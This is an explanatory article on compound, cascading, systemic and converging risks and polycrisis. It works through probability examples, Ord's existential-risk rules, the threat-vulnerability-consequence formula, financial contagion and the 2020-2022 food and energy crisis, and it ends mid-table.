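# Compound and converging risks: how trends in AI interact with other global catastrophic risks

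## Terms for risks that combine

Compound and converging risks arise when several processes act on the same danger, safeguard or society, so nobody can judge them well one hazard at a time. Disaster researchers, climate scientists, economists and scholars of global catastrophe have all studied them. Artificial intelligence (AI) became part of the subject more recently because it may change how likely or harmful some older dangers are, including cyberattack, engineered disease and nuclear war. Each field brought its own vocabulary, and the same word can mean different things in different fields.

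The 2018 wildfires in Attica, the region around Athens, which killed more than 100 people, are a typical case. *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) traces the disaster to strong winds, drought and extreme heat acting together. An early spring had also increased plant growth, which dried the soil faster than normal. Where people had built and how badly the authorities coordinated evacuation and firefighting also contributed. An assessment of the heat or the drought alone would have missed most of the danger.

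### The parts of a risk

A hazard is an event or process that can directly cause harm, such as a pathogen, a cyberattack or a war. Exposure is the people, assets and systems that the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is the properties of a system that determine how much harm a given hazard does to it. These definitions stay close to United Nations usage, which *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), also adopts.

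*Understanding polycrisis* (Mark, Holder and colleagues, 2025) expresses risk as hazard times vulnerability times exposure, so if any factor is zero, the risk is zero. In the paper's example, a bridge that would fall in a tornado is vulnerable to tornadoes, but if tornadoes almost never pass that way, its exposure is low, and so is its risk. Corrosion of the bridge's supports is a stress, a slow process that weakens a system's ability to stay in its normal state. A sudden burst of extreme wind is a trigger, a fast event that, combined with stresses, pushes a system into crisis.

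Some definitions of risk add a fourth factor. The UN definition cited in *Disaster Risk Science*, a paper on the geography of disasters, adds the capacity to cope, though the paper reports that scholars have reached no consensus even on "hazard" and "disaster risk". Simpson and colleagues instead add "response", arguing that what people do about a danger can itself create harm. The failed evacuation in Attica falls under response.

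Amplification is the process by which a system turns a hazard's direct damage into much larger harm. In March 2021 a container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal. The direct damage was small, but billions of dollars in trade income were lost because so much of the world's trade passes through the canal. That dependence was a vulnerability that existed before the ship got stuck, while amplification began afterwards, as the delays spread.

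A trend is a sustained change in one direction over years. For example, the yearly number of air passengers doubled from 2 to 4 billion between 2000 and 2019. A trend becomes a stress only where it weakens something. The growth of air travel weakened the containment of infectious disease, though it did a great deal of good elsewhere.

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of catastrophic loss of life and well-being worldwide. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of 10% or more of humanity, which today would be more than 800 million people. Stauffer and colleagues call that figure arbitrary and mention an alternative threshold of 25%, combined with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They put the deaths from COVID-19 at 6 to 20 million, about 0.1% of humanity, and conclude that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger. With the upper estimate of COVID-19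 deaths, the multiple is closer to 40, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale. The 10% threshold also has no time frame, even though losing a tenth of humanity in one year is very different from losing it over a century.

Lists of "global catastrophic risks" tend to name asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI, which are strictly hazards. The harm each would cause also depends on the condition of the world it strikes, such as whether a few crops from a few countries feed most people. A fuller account therefore has four elements: hazards, many of which societies create themselves; the vulnerability of the societies that face them; amplification once a hazard has struck; and latent risk, which exists now but becomes active only if the system enters a certain state.

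AI fits this scheme in two places, since it can be a hazard itself and progress in AI can also be a trend that affects hazards with quite different origins. Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts on which of 302 catalogued hazards could escalate to a global scale, and the resulting list had ten. The catalogue did not seem to contain the AI hazards discussed in the literature on catastrophe, but the briefing adds AI, together with climate change, as a process that can create, modify or amplify other hazards.

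### Five words for combination

The table gives the sense in which each term appears from here on.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compound risk | Risk from hazards or stresses that occur together and whose joint harm differs from the sum of their separate harms | A typhoon during a pandemic |
| Cascading risk | Risk that one failure causes the next in a chain | An earthquake and tsunami that lead to a nuclear meltdown |
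| Systemic risk | Risk that a whole system breaks down, as opposed to one of its parts | The failure of a banking system |
| Converging risk | Risk that grows because trends that were once separate come to act on the same hazard, system or safeguard | More contact with wildlife and more air travel, both raising the danger of a pandemic |
| Polycrisis | Crises in several systems that are causally linked and together do harm different from, and usually greater than, the sum of their separate harms | Pandemic, war and extreme weather, all straining food and energy supplies |

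"Compound" has the longest documented history of these terms. In *The growth in compound weather and climate event research* (2025), Brett, White and colleagues trace it to 1971, when Hewitt and Burton applied it to storms in which lightning, hail and wind each exceed damaging levels. In 2012 a special report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, widened the idea to three situations: extreme events that occur together or in succession, extreme events combined with conditions that make them worse, and events that are not extreme individually but are extreme in combination. Pescaroli and Alexander offered nearly the same list in 2018, according to UNDRR's *Scoping Study On Compound, Cascading And Systemic Risks In The Asia Pacific* (2021).

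Climate scientists had meanwhile begun to disagree about whether the parts of a compound event must be statistically related. Leonard and co-authors proposed in 2014 that an event is compound only if it depends on variables that are statistically dependent, meaning that knowing the value of one gives information about the value of the other. Two successive downpours from unrelated weather systems would then not count, even if they caused a severe flood. Zscheischler and co-authors included such cases in their 2018 definition, which requires only a combination of drivers or hazards that contributes to a risk, and the IPCC has since adopted their wording. In 2020 Zscheischler's group sorted compound events into four types: hazards that strike one place at the same time, hazards that strike one place in succession, hazards in several connected places, and hazards made worse by earlier conditions,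 as when rain falls on snow. The group was considering only weather and climate, but none of the four types is specific to them.

The definition in the table uses the word "differs" because a combination of events can make the total harm smaller than the sum, as well as larger. In the same summer as the Attica fires, drought cut harvests across northern and central Europe, while southern Europe had more rain than usual and good yields. According to Simpson and colleagues, the southern crops kept consumer prices from rising more sharply.

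"Systemic" came from finance. An early definition by Kaufman, from 1996, which UNDRR cites, concerned an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. That is hard to tell from a cascade, and many authors still use the two words for much the same thing. *Operationalizing systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment*, a paper on a European risk framework, defines systemic risk more broadly, as risk that arises from dependencies between the elements of a system and may affect the whole. It helps to use "cascading" for the mechanism and "systemic" for the extent of the damage, since a cascade may stop after two steps without the system breaking down, and a single shock that hits every part of a system at once may break it down without a cascade.

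"Converging risk" has no settled technical definition. Simpson and colleagues list ten terms for complex risks, from "aggregate" to "systemic", but "converging" is not among them, and the IPCC had formally defined only two of the ten. In general writing, "converging" often means little more than that several bad things are happening. In the table, the term has a narrower meaning, which requires at least two trends acting on the same target. This differs from compound risk, which concerns events or stresses that are present together, because convergence concerns the direction of change and can raise the danger for years before any event takes place.

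"Polycrisis" differs from the other four terms because it refers to harm already under way. The usual definition comes from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, whose researchers call a global polycrisis "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" in ways that harm humanity's prospects. They count something as a crisis only when it does sudden and serious harm to many people. Mark and colleagues instead define a crisis as a period of high and usually rising risk in which someone must make urgent decisions. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 fits their definition but would hardly count under the institute's, because no nuclear exchange followed. Their definition is more useful for preventing catastrophes, since it recognises a crisis before the harm occurs. Crises are easier to measure under the institute's definition, because actual harm leaves records more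 reliably than near misses do.

### Three borderline cases

Two disasters can coincide by chance, as when Typhoon Goni struck the Philippines in November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The typhoon drove people into crowded health centres, where the virus could spread more easily, and damaged the main COVID-19 laboratory, so testing stopped. Zaidi, whose 2018 definition UNDRR also reports, would call this a compound risk because the events were independent. Leonard's rule would exclude it for the same reason, and Simpson and colleagues use "aggregation" for risks with independent drivers, such as a wildfire and an earthquake that coincide. By the definition in the table, Goni was a compound disaster because the storm and the pandemic each made the other more harmful. If the storm had struck an island with no infections and no call on the same doctors, the two harms would only have added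 up, and "coincidence" would be the right word. The label therefore depends on whether the harms interact, while any interaction between the causes affects how often such pairs occur.

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 in Japan led to the meltdown at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and UNDRR counts the case among the earliest that people called a "cascading disaster". Under Zaidi's definition it is not a compound case, but under the IPCC's 2012 wording it would be, because the extremes came in succession. An event can be both, since a cascade's harms also compound where a radiation emergency hinders relief for flood victims. Both labels are useful to an analyst, who can study the cascade to find where a higher sea wall or a better-placed generator would have broken the chain, and the compounding to find what the rescue services would need if the chain held.

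The hardest case to classify is one slow trend that worsens two unrelated hazards. Suppose progress in AI made both cyberattacks and the design of dangerous pathogens easier. The hazards would no longer be independent, because both would become more likely in the same years and for the same reason. Anyone who estimated each from its own history would underestimate the chance of facing both. This is not a cascade, because neither hazard triggers the other. It is also not convergence, which requires several trends that worsen the same hazard, but it would become convergence if, for example, the laboratory equipment needed to make a pathogen also became cheaper. The risk is compound only when the attack and the outbreak, or the strain of preparing for them, occur at the same time.

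### The dispute over "polycrisis"

Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s to describe how the planet's problems are connected. Jean-Claude Juncker, then President of the European Commission, later applied it to Europe's simultaneous troubles over migration, finance and Brexit. It became famous at the World Economic Forum's January 2023 meeting in Davos, when *Time* magazine called it the buzzword of the day, and it immediately drew objections.

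Some critics said that "polycrisis" is only a new name for something old, since crises have always overlapped, as they did in the 1930s and 1970s. Others said that the word hides who is responsible, because treating all crises as entangled implies that no particular company, government or class caused them. Mark and colleagues also report the objections that observers may see links between largely unrelated events, and that some crises prompt cooperation that eases others.

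Defenders of the term do not claim that the present polycrisis is the first. They hold that today's connections span the whole planet, and Mark and colleagues add that human pressure on the climate and ecosystems now underlies other crises to an unprecedented degree. Their better reply is that the strict definition requires anyone who uses the word to show that one crisis made another worse, not just that the two overlapped. Advocates have not yet fully met this requirement, since they maintain that the crises of the 2020s are certainly connected but admit that exactly how remains unclear. The word is therefore useful for a pair of crises with a documented link, but its application to the whole decade is still a hypothesis.

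On responsibility, the defenders reply that a system can cause harm while particular actors are also to blame. Seventy-eight fossil fuel and cement producers, some of them states, account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and they operate in an economy that makes such production very profitable. Mark and colleagues go further and define crisis around decisions, so that delay and bad judgement count among the causes. This only partly answers the critics, because the Cascade Institute's definition does not require an author to name anybody, and a diagram of arrows between "economy", "climate" and "conflict" can leave out every person who made a choice. The remedy is to include those people in the diagram, and it applies equally to "systemic risk", a term that has attracted far less anger.

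To explain why a danger grows, an analyst needs to know how trends interact when they affect the same hazard or safeguard, how changed conditions make a familiar hazard severe, and what turns a dormant risk into an acute danger. None of the five terms explains that growth by itself.

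## How probabilities and losses combine

Two hazards can interact in three ways. A shared cause can make them more likely to strike in the same year, one can raise the probability of the other, or together they can do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. A single disaster may involve all three, but a policy that reduces one kind of interaction may do nothing about another. People also mistake one kind for another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that services which fail at the same time may share a weakness, so the correlation alone does not show that one failure caused the next.

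### Shared causes and triggers

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared cause can matter. If two hazards each have a 1% probability in any year and are independent, the probability that both occur in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%, or once in 10,000 years on average.

Now suppose that a stress, such as a long recession that reduces funding for public services, is present in 10% of years. Each hazard has a probability of 8.2% in those years and 0.2% in the others. Each still averages 1%, because 0.1 × 8.2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 1%. But both hazards now occur together in 0.1 × 0.082² + 0.9 × 0.002² = 0.068% of years, or about once in 1,500 years, which is nearly seven times as often as before.

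The hazards do not affect each other in this example, but one striking is evidence that the stress is present. The chance of the stress is then 82%, so the probability of the other hazard that year is 6.8% instead of 1%.

The probability of at least one hazard falls slightly, from 1.99% to 1.93%. Hazard events still average two per century, so if more of them happen in the same year, more years have none.

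The effect grows quickly with the number of hazards. Three independent hazards of this size would coincide once in a million years, but under the same stress they would coincide about once in 18,000 years, or 55 times as often. Doubling the frequency of the stress would make the two hazards coincide about twice as often. Doubling its strength, so that each hazard had a 16.4% probability in bad years, would make them coincide about four times as often, because both probabilities double and are multiplied together.

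One hazard can also trigger another without any shared stress. Suppose that hazard A, when it occurs, raises the probability of hazard B that year from 1% to 20%.

| Case | Hazard A | Hazard B | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Shared stress | 1% | 1% | 0.068% | 1.93% |
| A raises the probability of B | 1% | 1.19% | 0.20% | 1.99% |

In the last row, B has become more common overall, so preventing A would also prevent some occurrences of B. If a shared stress drives both, preventing A would not change B's probability, and only action on the stress or on B would make B less likely. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards, which can fail together if they share a weakness.

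### Why expected losses still add up

Expected loss is the average loss per year over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If each hazard causes a loss of 100 units whenever it strikes, each has an expected loss of 1 unit a year and the pair has an expected loss of 2. These figures are the same under the shared stress as under independence, because each loss adds the same amount to the average whether or not the other hazard strikes in the same year.

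Sienicki and Sienicki state that the expected total of any number of losses equals the sum of their expected values, whether or not the losses are independent. They require the losses to be in the same units, cover the same period, and be counted only once, conditions that are easy to break in practice. If one team attributes a death to a war and another attributes it to the famine that followed, adding their figures counts that death twice.

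Years with losses of 200 units are nearly seven times as common under the shared stress, even though the average annual loss is unchanged. An insurer with reserves of 150 units would therefore go bankrupt nearly seven times as often, with no change in its average claims. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results vary, rises by less than 3% in this example, so anyone who looked only at the average and the standard deviation would conclude that little had changed.

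The average does change if one hazard makes the other more likely, since B then occurs more often and the pair's expected loss rises to 2.19. It also changes if the losses themselves interact. Let *I* be the extra loss when both hazards strike, beyond the sum of their separate losses. Then

expected loss = *p*(A) × loss from A + *p*(B) × loss from B + *p*(A and B) × *I*.

Suppose that hospitals can cope with either hazard but not with both, so that a double disaster costs 500 units instead of 200 and *I* is 300. The expected loss is 2.03 if the hazards are independent and 2.20 under the shared stress, a modest difference. If a double disaster instead broke the whole system and cost 10,000 units, the expected loss would be 2.98 with independent hazards and 8.62 under the shared stress. More than three-quarters of the 8.62 would come from double disasters, which occur in one year in 1,500.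 Correlation therefore affects the average loss only through the interaction of losses, but when that interaction is very large, it can account for most of the expected loss.

*I* can also be negative. If an earthquake has already flattened a warehouse, a flood later that year cannot ruin it again, so the combined loss is smaller than the sum of the losses each would cause alone. Sienicki and Sienicki write total loss as a general function of all the disturbances and the dependencies between them, and leave open whether those dependencies spread the damage or contain it. They do not claim that systemic risk always exceeds the sum of its parts, or that a chain of compounding failures is more likely than one large direct blow, since the mathematics does not show this.

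### Ord's rules for catastrophes that can happen only once

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses an extreme case of negative interaction in *The Precipice* (2020). He considers existential catastrophes, which permanently destroy humanity's potential, whether through extinction or in some other way. A second such catastrophe could not destroy that potential again, so the relevant probability is that of at least one occurring.

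For independent risks, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each. Two risks of 10% therefore make a total risk of 19%, because 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19. When the risks are small, adding them gives nearly the right answer. Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of existential risks, which makes the total slightly lower than independence would suggest. This assumes that the probability of each risk stays fixed, but someone who discovers a stress shared by two risks may well have reason to raise both probabilities.

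Multiplying survival probabilities also changes which risk most deserves attention. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance from 4% to 9% helps more than raising the second from 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) instead of 3.2% (4% × 80%). They prove that the best plan puts first the risks with the lowest ratio of survival chance to the improvement in that chance per dollar.

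In their experiments, a total of 2,072 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks. They spread the money more evenly than was optimal. They responded sensibly to how much good the money would do, but gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

This finding does not carry straight over to real budgets, because the computer-generated risks in the first experiment had survival chances from 1% to 99%, and few people think real risks are so close to certain catastrophe. For two risks with survival chances of 90% and 99%, improving the first by one point raises overall survival by 0.99 points, while improving the second by one point raises it by 0.90 points. Ord notes that the effect matters little when all the risks are close to zero.

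Ord also contributed the idea of a risk factor, which the reference entry *Existential risk factor* defines as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. A security factor is anything that decreases that probability. War between great powers is a common example of a risk factor, because it might lead to catastrophe by many routes even if the war itself did not end humanity's prospects. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, an analysis done mostly at the charity Founders Pledge, traces these routes and sorts them into three groups.

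The shared stress in the worked example is a risk factor. If it disappeared and each hazard stayed at 0.2% every year, the probability of at least one hazard occurring would fall from 1.93% to 0.40%. Eliminating one of the two hazards would only lower it to 1%. Removing the stress therefore lowers the probability more than removing either hazard, which is the best argument for studying risk factors.

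But the contributions of factors and hazards overlap. In the example, the reductions from removing only the stress, only hazard A or only hazard B add up to about 3.4 percentage points, although the total risk is only 1.93%. This overlap matters for Ord's "principle of proportionality", which says that when risks are equally tractable, or their tractability can't be compared, the world should give each risk resources in proportion to its contribution to the total. The rule makes sense for a list of separate risks, but adding risk factors to the list would count the same danger several times.

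*A critique of The Precipice chapter 6 the risk landscape* praises Ord's mathematics of combined risks but raises a related objection. Ord gives several ways to judge a risk's importance, it argues, but no method for using them together. If one person ranks AI first because it has the highest probability, and another ranks nuclear war first because it is also a risk factor, they have no agreed way to settle the disagreement. The paper also finds that the source Ord credits for the proportionality principle states it only as a conjecture. These are good reasons to doubt a ranking built on the principle, but they don't affect the probability rules.

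The quality of the inputs is a more basic limit. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that his figures are meant only to show "the right order of magnitude". In the worked example, correcting for correlation changes the total by 3%, which is not worth arguing about when the inputs could be wrong by a factor of several. The sevenfold change in double disasters may still be worth arguing about.

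### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

So far the question has been how separate hazards combine. Several trends can also act on one hazard, and there the effects may multiply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, uses a formula that is common in American national security work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

Threat covers the actors who might do harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the resulting harm. In the federation's example, polio once scored high on all three. Vaccination campaigns then cut both vulnerability and the effective threat, which sharply reduced the risk without eliminating the virus.

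If a risk is the product of three factors and each rises by 50%, the risk is multiplied by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. Three specialists who each reported a 50% increase in their own field might well miss this, and adding the three increases would give a factor of only 2.5. For small changes the difference hardly matters, since three rises of 5% increase the risk by 15.8%, compared with 15% if they are added.

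The Federation of American Scientists argues that AI may raise all three factors at once by making attackers more capable, systems more complex and opaque, and the time to respond shorter. The formula shows why raising them together would be worrying, but it isn't evidence that any factor has risen by 50%. If AI also helped defenders cut vulnerability by a third, that would cancel a 50% rise in threat.

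The formula gives the exact expected loss from a type of attack if threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the average loss from a successful attack. Even then, a 50% rise is not always possible, because a vulnerability of 80% cannot become 120%.

Analysts seldom have such numbers and may use scores from 1 to 5 instead. Moving from 2 to 3 raises the score by 50%, but the danger may not rise by the same proportion. The result also depends on how many factors the analyst uses. The federation's report splits threat into intent × capability. If intent, capability, vulnerability and consequence each rose by 50%, the risk would be 5.1 times as high, compared with 3.4 times if threat were a single factor that rose by 50%.

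The factors also depend on each other. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that methods built on the formula can misdirect money for protection against terrorism. For example, a port might be unguarded in half of all years, when any attack succeeds, and well guarded in the other half, when every attack fails. Attackers watch the port and strike with 20% probability in unguarded years and never in guarded ones. The average threat is 10% and the average vulnerability is 50%, so if a successful attack causes a loss of 100 units, the formula gives an expected annual loss of 5. The true figure is 10, because attacks happen only when the port is unguarded.

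At a second port, the threat is steady at 12% and the vulnerability at 60%, so the expected loss is 7.2. Under the formula, the money would go to the second port, although the first is in more danger. *On the Complex Quantification of Risk* (Haimes, 2011) describes the same dependence in general terms, as a link between a specific threat and the state of the system that terrorists target.

The Federation of American Scientists accepts the point and calls its formula a heuristic, not a literal equation, because attackers adapt and weaknesses shift in response to defences. As a heuristic, it helps analysts remember to consider all three factors and ask which would be easiest to reduce, but it is a poor basis for ranking two dangers with similar scores.

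### Interaction coefficients without data

An analyst can put all of this into a single number by scoring two risks, multiplying the scores together, multiplying the result by an "interaction coefficient" and adding that product to the total. Readers have reason to distrust any such coefficient that comes without data, however precise it looks.

Joint disasters are too rare to estimate their probability directly from the historical record. In the worked example, the chance of a century without a double disaster is 99% if the hazards are independent and about 93% under the shared stress. A hundred years of records would therefore almost certainly look the same in both cases, even though a double disaster is nearly seven times as likely under the shared stress.

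A coefficient also can't be interpreted without knowing what scale it applies to. If three factors each rise by 50%, their product rises to about 3.4 times its original value. This is a strong interaction on an additive scale, but no interaction on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition.

Sienicki and Sienicki require evidence for the disturbances, the dependencies, the measure of loss and the probabilities before anyone applies their general formula. Some of these are easier to observe than the joint disaster. Researchers can study how often a stress occurs and how much more common each hazard is during it, perhaps by pooling records from many countries. Bayesian networks offer one way to combine these estimates. Where even these estimates are missing, it is better to run the calculation once with no interaction between the hazards and once with a strong one, and to publish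 both results. If both results lead to the same decision, there is no need to estimate the strength of the interaction.

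## How a crisis in one system spreads to others

*Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) presents a simple model from the Cascade Institute of how a crisis in one system, such as banking, can spread to another, such as the food supply. The model explains a crisis by the stresses that made the system vulnerable and the trigger that set the crisis off. It then traces how the stresses and the trigger can each affect a second system.

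### Stresses, triggers and crises

A system such as a health service or the world grain trade varies from day to day, but feedbacks keep it within a normal range. If wheat becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, farmers plant more and the shortage eases. Stresses weaken such feedbacks over years or decades. A trigger, which acts within seconds to weeks, can then push the system out of its normal range. Lawrence and colleagues use the term "systemic crisis" for the harmful instability that follows.

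Researchers often picture a system as a ball in a valley. Stresses make the valley shallower, so a push that would once have left the ball inside now sends it over the edge. The stresses and the push are both needed, since even a hard push does not move the ball out of a deep valley, and the ball may stay in a shallow one for years if no push comes.

The financial crisis of 2008 fits this pattern well. For years banks had traded complicated securities built on overvalued American housing, and they held so many of each other's securities that losses at one bank threatened the others. The bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 triggered the crisis. It ended when central banks rescued large lenders and cut interest rates, but the world economy settled into a new stable state with weak demand and low growth. A system may therefore not return to its earlier state after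 a crisis, and the new state can itself be harmful.

Stresses build slowly enough to be somewhat predictable, whereas triggers are mostly local and random. Lawrence and colleagues therefore concentrate on stresses, arguing that triggers are so plentiful that preventing one leaves many others. This focus is sensible for prevention but makes the model hard to test. After a crisis, almost any slow trend can be described as one of its stresses, and the guide acknowledges that no analysis of stresses has yet predicted precisely when and where a system would tip. The model explains a crisis only when an analyst can show which feedback a stress weakened, and how.

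### Three pathways between systems

Common stresses, domino effects or feedbacks can link crises in different systems. An ageing population is a common stress because it raises demand for health care and shrinks the workforce that pays for it. It links health and public finance, just as the recession linked two hazards in the earlier worked example. A single event can also be a common trigger for crises in two systems, such as a war that interrupts exports of both food and fuel.

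In a domino effect, a crisis in one system worsens the stresses in another or triggers a crisis there. For example, COVID-19 deepened inequality, and the large sums governments spent to support households and firms contributed to inflation.

Feedback occurs when the effects of a crisis change the crisis itself. A pandemic fills hospitals, overloaded hospitals treat and isolate patients less well, and the outbreak grows. Some feedback eases a crisis, as when a high oil price causes a recession, which reduces demand for oil and lowers the price.

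Lawrence and colleagues divide the links into four finer types, according to whether a stress, trigger or crisis in one system acts on a stress, trigger or crisis in the other. The coarser division is more useful for choosing a remedy. A barrier between two systems, such as a rule that keeps banks from speculating in grain, can stop a domino effect but not a stress that reaches both systems from outside. A feedback grows with each cycle, so acting early is much more effective than acting late.

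### Slow pressure, simultaneous stresses and spreading failure

*Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes three patterns that recur in large crises. Pressure can build for years and then release suddenly, several stresses can act on one system at the same time, and a failure can spread through a tightly connected network. These patterns usually appear together. Slow stresses combine within several systems, triggers tip those systems into crisis at nearly the same time, and the crises merge and spread.

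Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe a system as overloaded when stress exceeds its coping capacity. A hospital with 100 beds is overloaded if 101 patients arrive, or if 80 arrive when a staff shortage has closed 25 beds. Trends that reduce coping capacity are therefore as dangerous as trends that add stress. They suggest that greater connection does both, because it makes electrical grids and financial markets harder for managers to understand.

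They also distinguish stresses that multiply from stresses that add. Malaria is an example of the first kind, because an outbreak needs both a parasite and a mosquito, and removing either prevents it. They write that any one additive stress could be enough to cause a crisis alone, but this is true only if that stress exceeds the system's capacity. If a system can bear 100 units of stress, two stresses of 60 units each would make it fail, but removing either one would prevent the failure.

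Homer-Dixon and colleagues' main example is again 2008, but this time it covers oil as well as finance. The price of a barrel rose from $90 in January to nearly $150 by the middle of the year, then fell below $50 by December. Demand had been growing by 1 to 2% a year, led by China and India, while a growing share of the world's oil came from declining fields. Cheap credit had contributed to the growth in demand and also gave speculators money to bet on oil. They propose that expensive petrol then helped to start the financial crisis. When the American price passed $4 a gallon in June 2008, families in distant suburbs of California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida could no longer afford both their commute and their mortgage.

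The evidence for this last link is weak. The paper says that researchers do not agree on what triggered the crisis, and American house prices were already falling and mortgage lenders failing before the oil price peaked. Expensive petrol probably made some defaults worse, but it is unlikely to have caused the crisis. The evidence that the crisis lowered the oil price is much stronger, since world trade collapsed in the autumn and oil fell by nearly $100 in three months.

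Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect more crises of this kind because the world economy has become larger relative to nature, more connected and less diverse. They acknowledge that critics may find this too pessimistic, since past crises have often led people to innovate and adapt. They reply that markets innovate poorly where nobody owns the thing at risk, such as a stable climate. They add that societies used to recover with help from unaffected places, and a crisis that reaches everywhere would leave none. The second reply is stronger, but it applies only to a crisis that widespread. In 2008, governments and central banks still had trillions of dollars to stop the collapse.

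### Why connection helps with small shocks and hurts with large ones

Connections can protect a system as well as endanger it. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proved that the same network of banks can show either effect, depending on the size of the shock.

Suppose ten banks have lent to each other, and each can lose up to 10 units without failing. One bank then collapses and cannot repay the others. The table shows how many more banks fail as a result.

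| How the banks are linked | Unpaid debt of 45 | Unpaid debt of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank has lent to all the others | 0 | 9 |
| Each bank has lent to only one other, in a ring | 4 | 9 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 4 | 4 |

When every bank has lent to every other, an unpaid debt of 45 units costs each of the nine surviving banks 5 units, which they can absorb. In the ring, the whole loss falls on a single creditor, which fails and passes the remaining loss to the next bank. But nine banks can absorb only 90 units between them, so an unpaid debt of 180 units causes every bank in the fully linked network to fail. The separate groups do worse than the fully linked network when the debt is 45 units and much better when it is 180.

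Separating the banks leaves depositors and others outside the network with more of the loss. In the last case the four creditor banks absorb 40 units and those outside the network bear 140, compared with 90 when all the banks are linked. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, sparse links likewise protect the rest of the system by leaving more of a large loss with the failed bank's other creditors. A government that wants to divide a banking system into compartments must therefore also decide who will bear the losses inside each one.

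These theorems are about debt and do not automatically apply to food or electricity. Debt has a sharp threshold because a bank either can pay or cannot. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast this with supply links between industries. In earlier models of those links, the number of connections mattered little, but how unevenly they were distributed mattered a great deal. An economy in which most firms depend on a few suppliers is fragile even if it has few links in total.

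Haldane (2009), then responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, made a similar point about hubs in *Rethinking the financial network*. A network with a few large hubs and many small members withstands random failures well, because most of them hit small members, but it can stop working when a hub fails. A long calm period is weak evidence of safety, since it may mean only that no hub has failed yet.

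Haldane also showed that the losses people fear can exceed the actual losses. When Lehman failed, traders believed it backed about $5 trillion of credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against unpaid debts. Net payments on those contracts came to only about $5 billion, but nobody knew in advance which banks would lose money, so banks stopped lending to one another. The bank model above leaves out this kind of panic, so it may understate how fast a real failure spreads.

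Loss of diversity among firms is another danger, and it can result from each firm's sensible efforts to protect itself. Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of loan, and each kind collapses in 10% of years, independently of the other. If each bank holds a different kind, each fails in 10% of years and both fail together in 1%. If both banks instead split their money equally between the two kinds and can survive losing half of it, each fails in only 1% of years, but they always fail together. If they cannot survive losing half, they fail together in 19% of years. According to Haldane, this loss of diversity occurred before 2008, as firms spread into the same new businesses and came to resemble each other.

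Homer-Dixon and colleagues add that connection and uniformity reinforce each other, since common standards make it easier to form links, and those links spread the standards further. They also note benefits, such as faster help for a part that has failed. In practice, that help depends on whether the parts expected to provide it are still working when they are needed.

### The food and energy crisis of 2020 to 2022

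Between 2020 and 2022, a pandemic, a war, extreme weather and trade restrictions all affected food and energy. The food price index of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), where 100 is the average for 2014 to 2016, rose from about 98 in 2020 to a record of about 160 in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. UN agencies estimated in 2023 that about 735 million people were undernourished in 2022, 122 million more than in 2019.

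On the same UN estimates, the whole increase in hunger had taken place by 2021, before the war began, so wartime food prices do not explain it. Most of the increase came in 2020, when lockdowns had cut incomes and food was still fairly cheap. Roughly three-fifths of the rise in the food price index also came before the invasion, since the index had already reached about 135 in January 2022. The war may still have done great harm by preventing a recovery, but showing this would require an estimate of how many people would have gone hungry in 2022 without it.

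Modern farming depended on fossil fuels for machinery, irrigation and fertiliser long before the pandemic. Homer-Dixon and colleagues gave this as one reason food prices had followed oil prices in an earlier crisis, when the average world price of food nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. The grain trade also relied on few exporters. Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the two countries together supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports.

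The war in Ukraine helped trigger both the food and energy crises by interrupting Ukrainian grain shipments and Russian gas supplies to Europe. European gas prices, which had begun to climb in 2021, briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, more than ten times their level at the start of 2021. Natural gas is the main raw material for nitrogen fertiliser, so fertiliser became more expensive too. Meanwhile, India had its hottest March on record, which damaged the wheat crop, and in May 2022 it banned most wheat exports. Indonesia stopped exporting palm oil for about three weeks that spring.

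The links in this account differ a good deal in how well the evidence supports them.

| Link | Pathway | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdowns cut incomes, and hunger rose | Domino effect | Good: the largest rise in hunger came in 2020, before the peak in food prices |
| Government support and shipping delays raised inflation | Domino effect | Good for the direction, poor for the share due to each |
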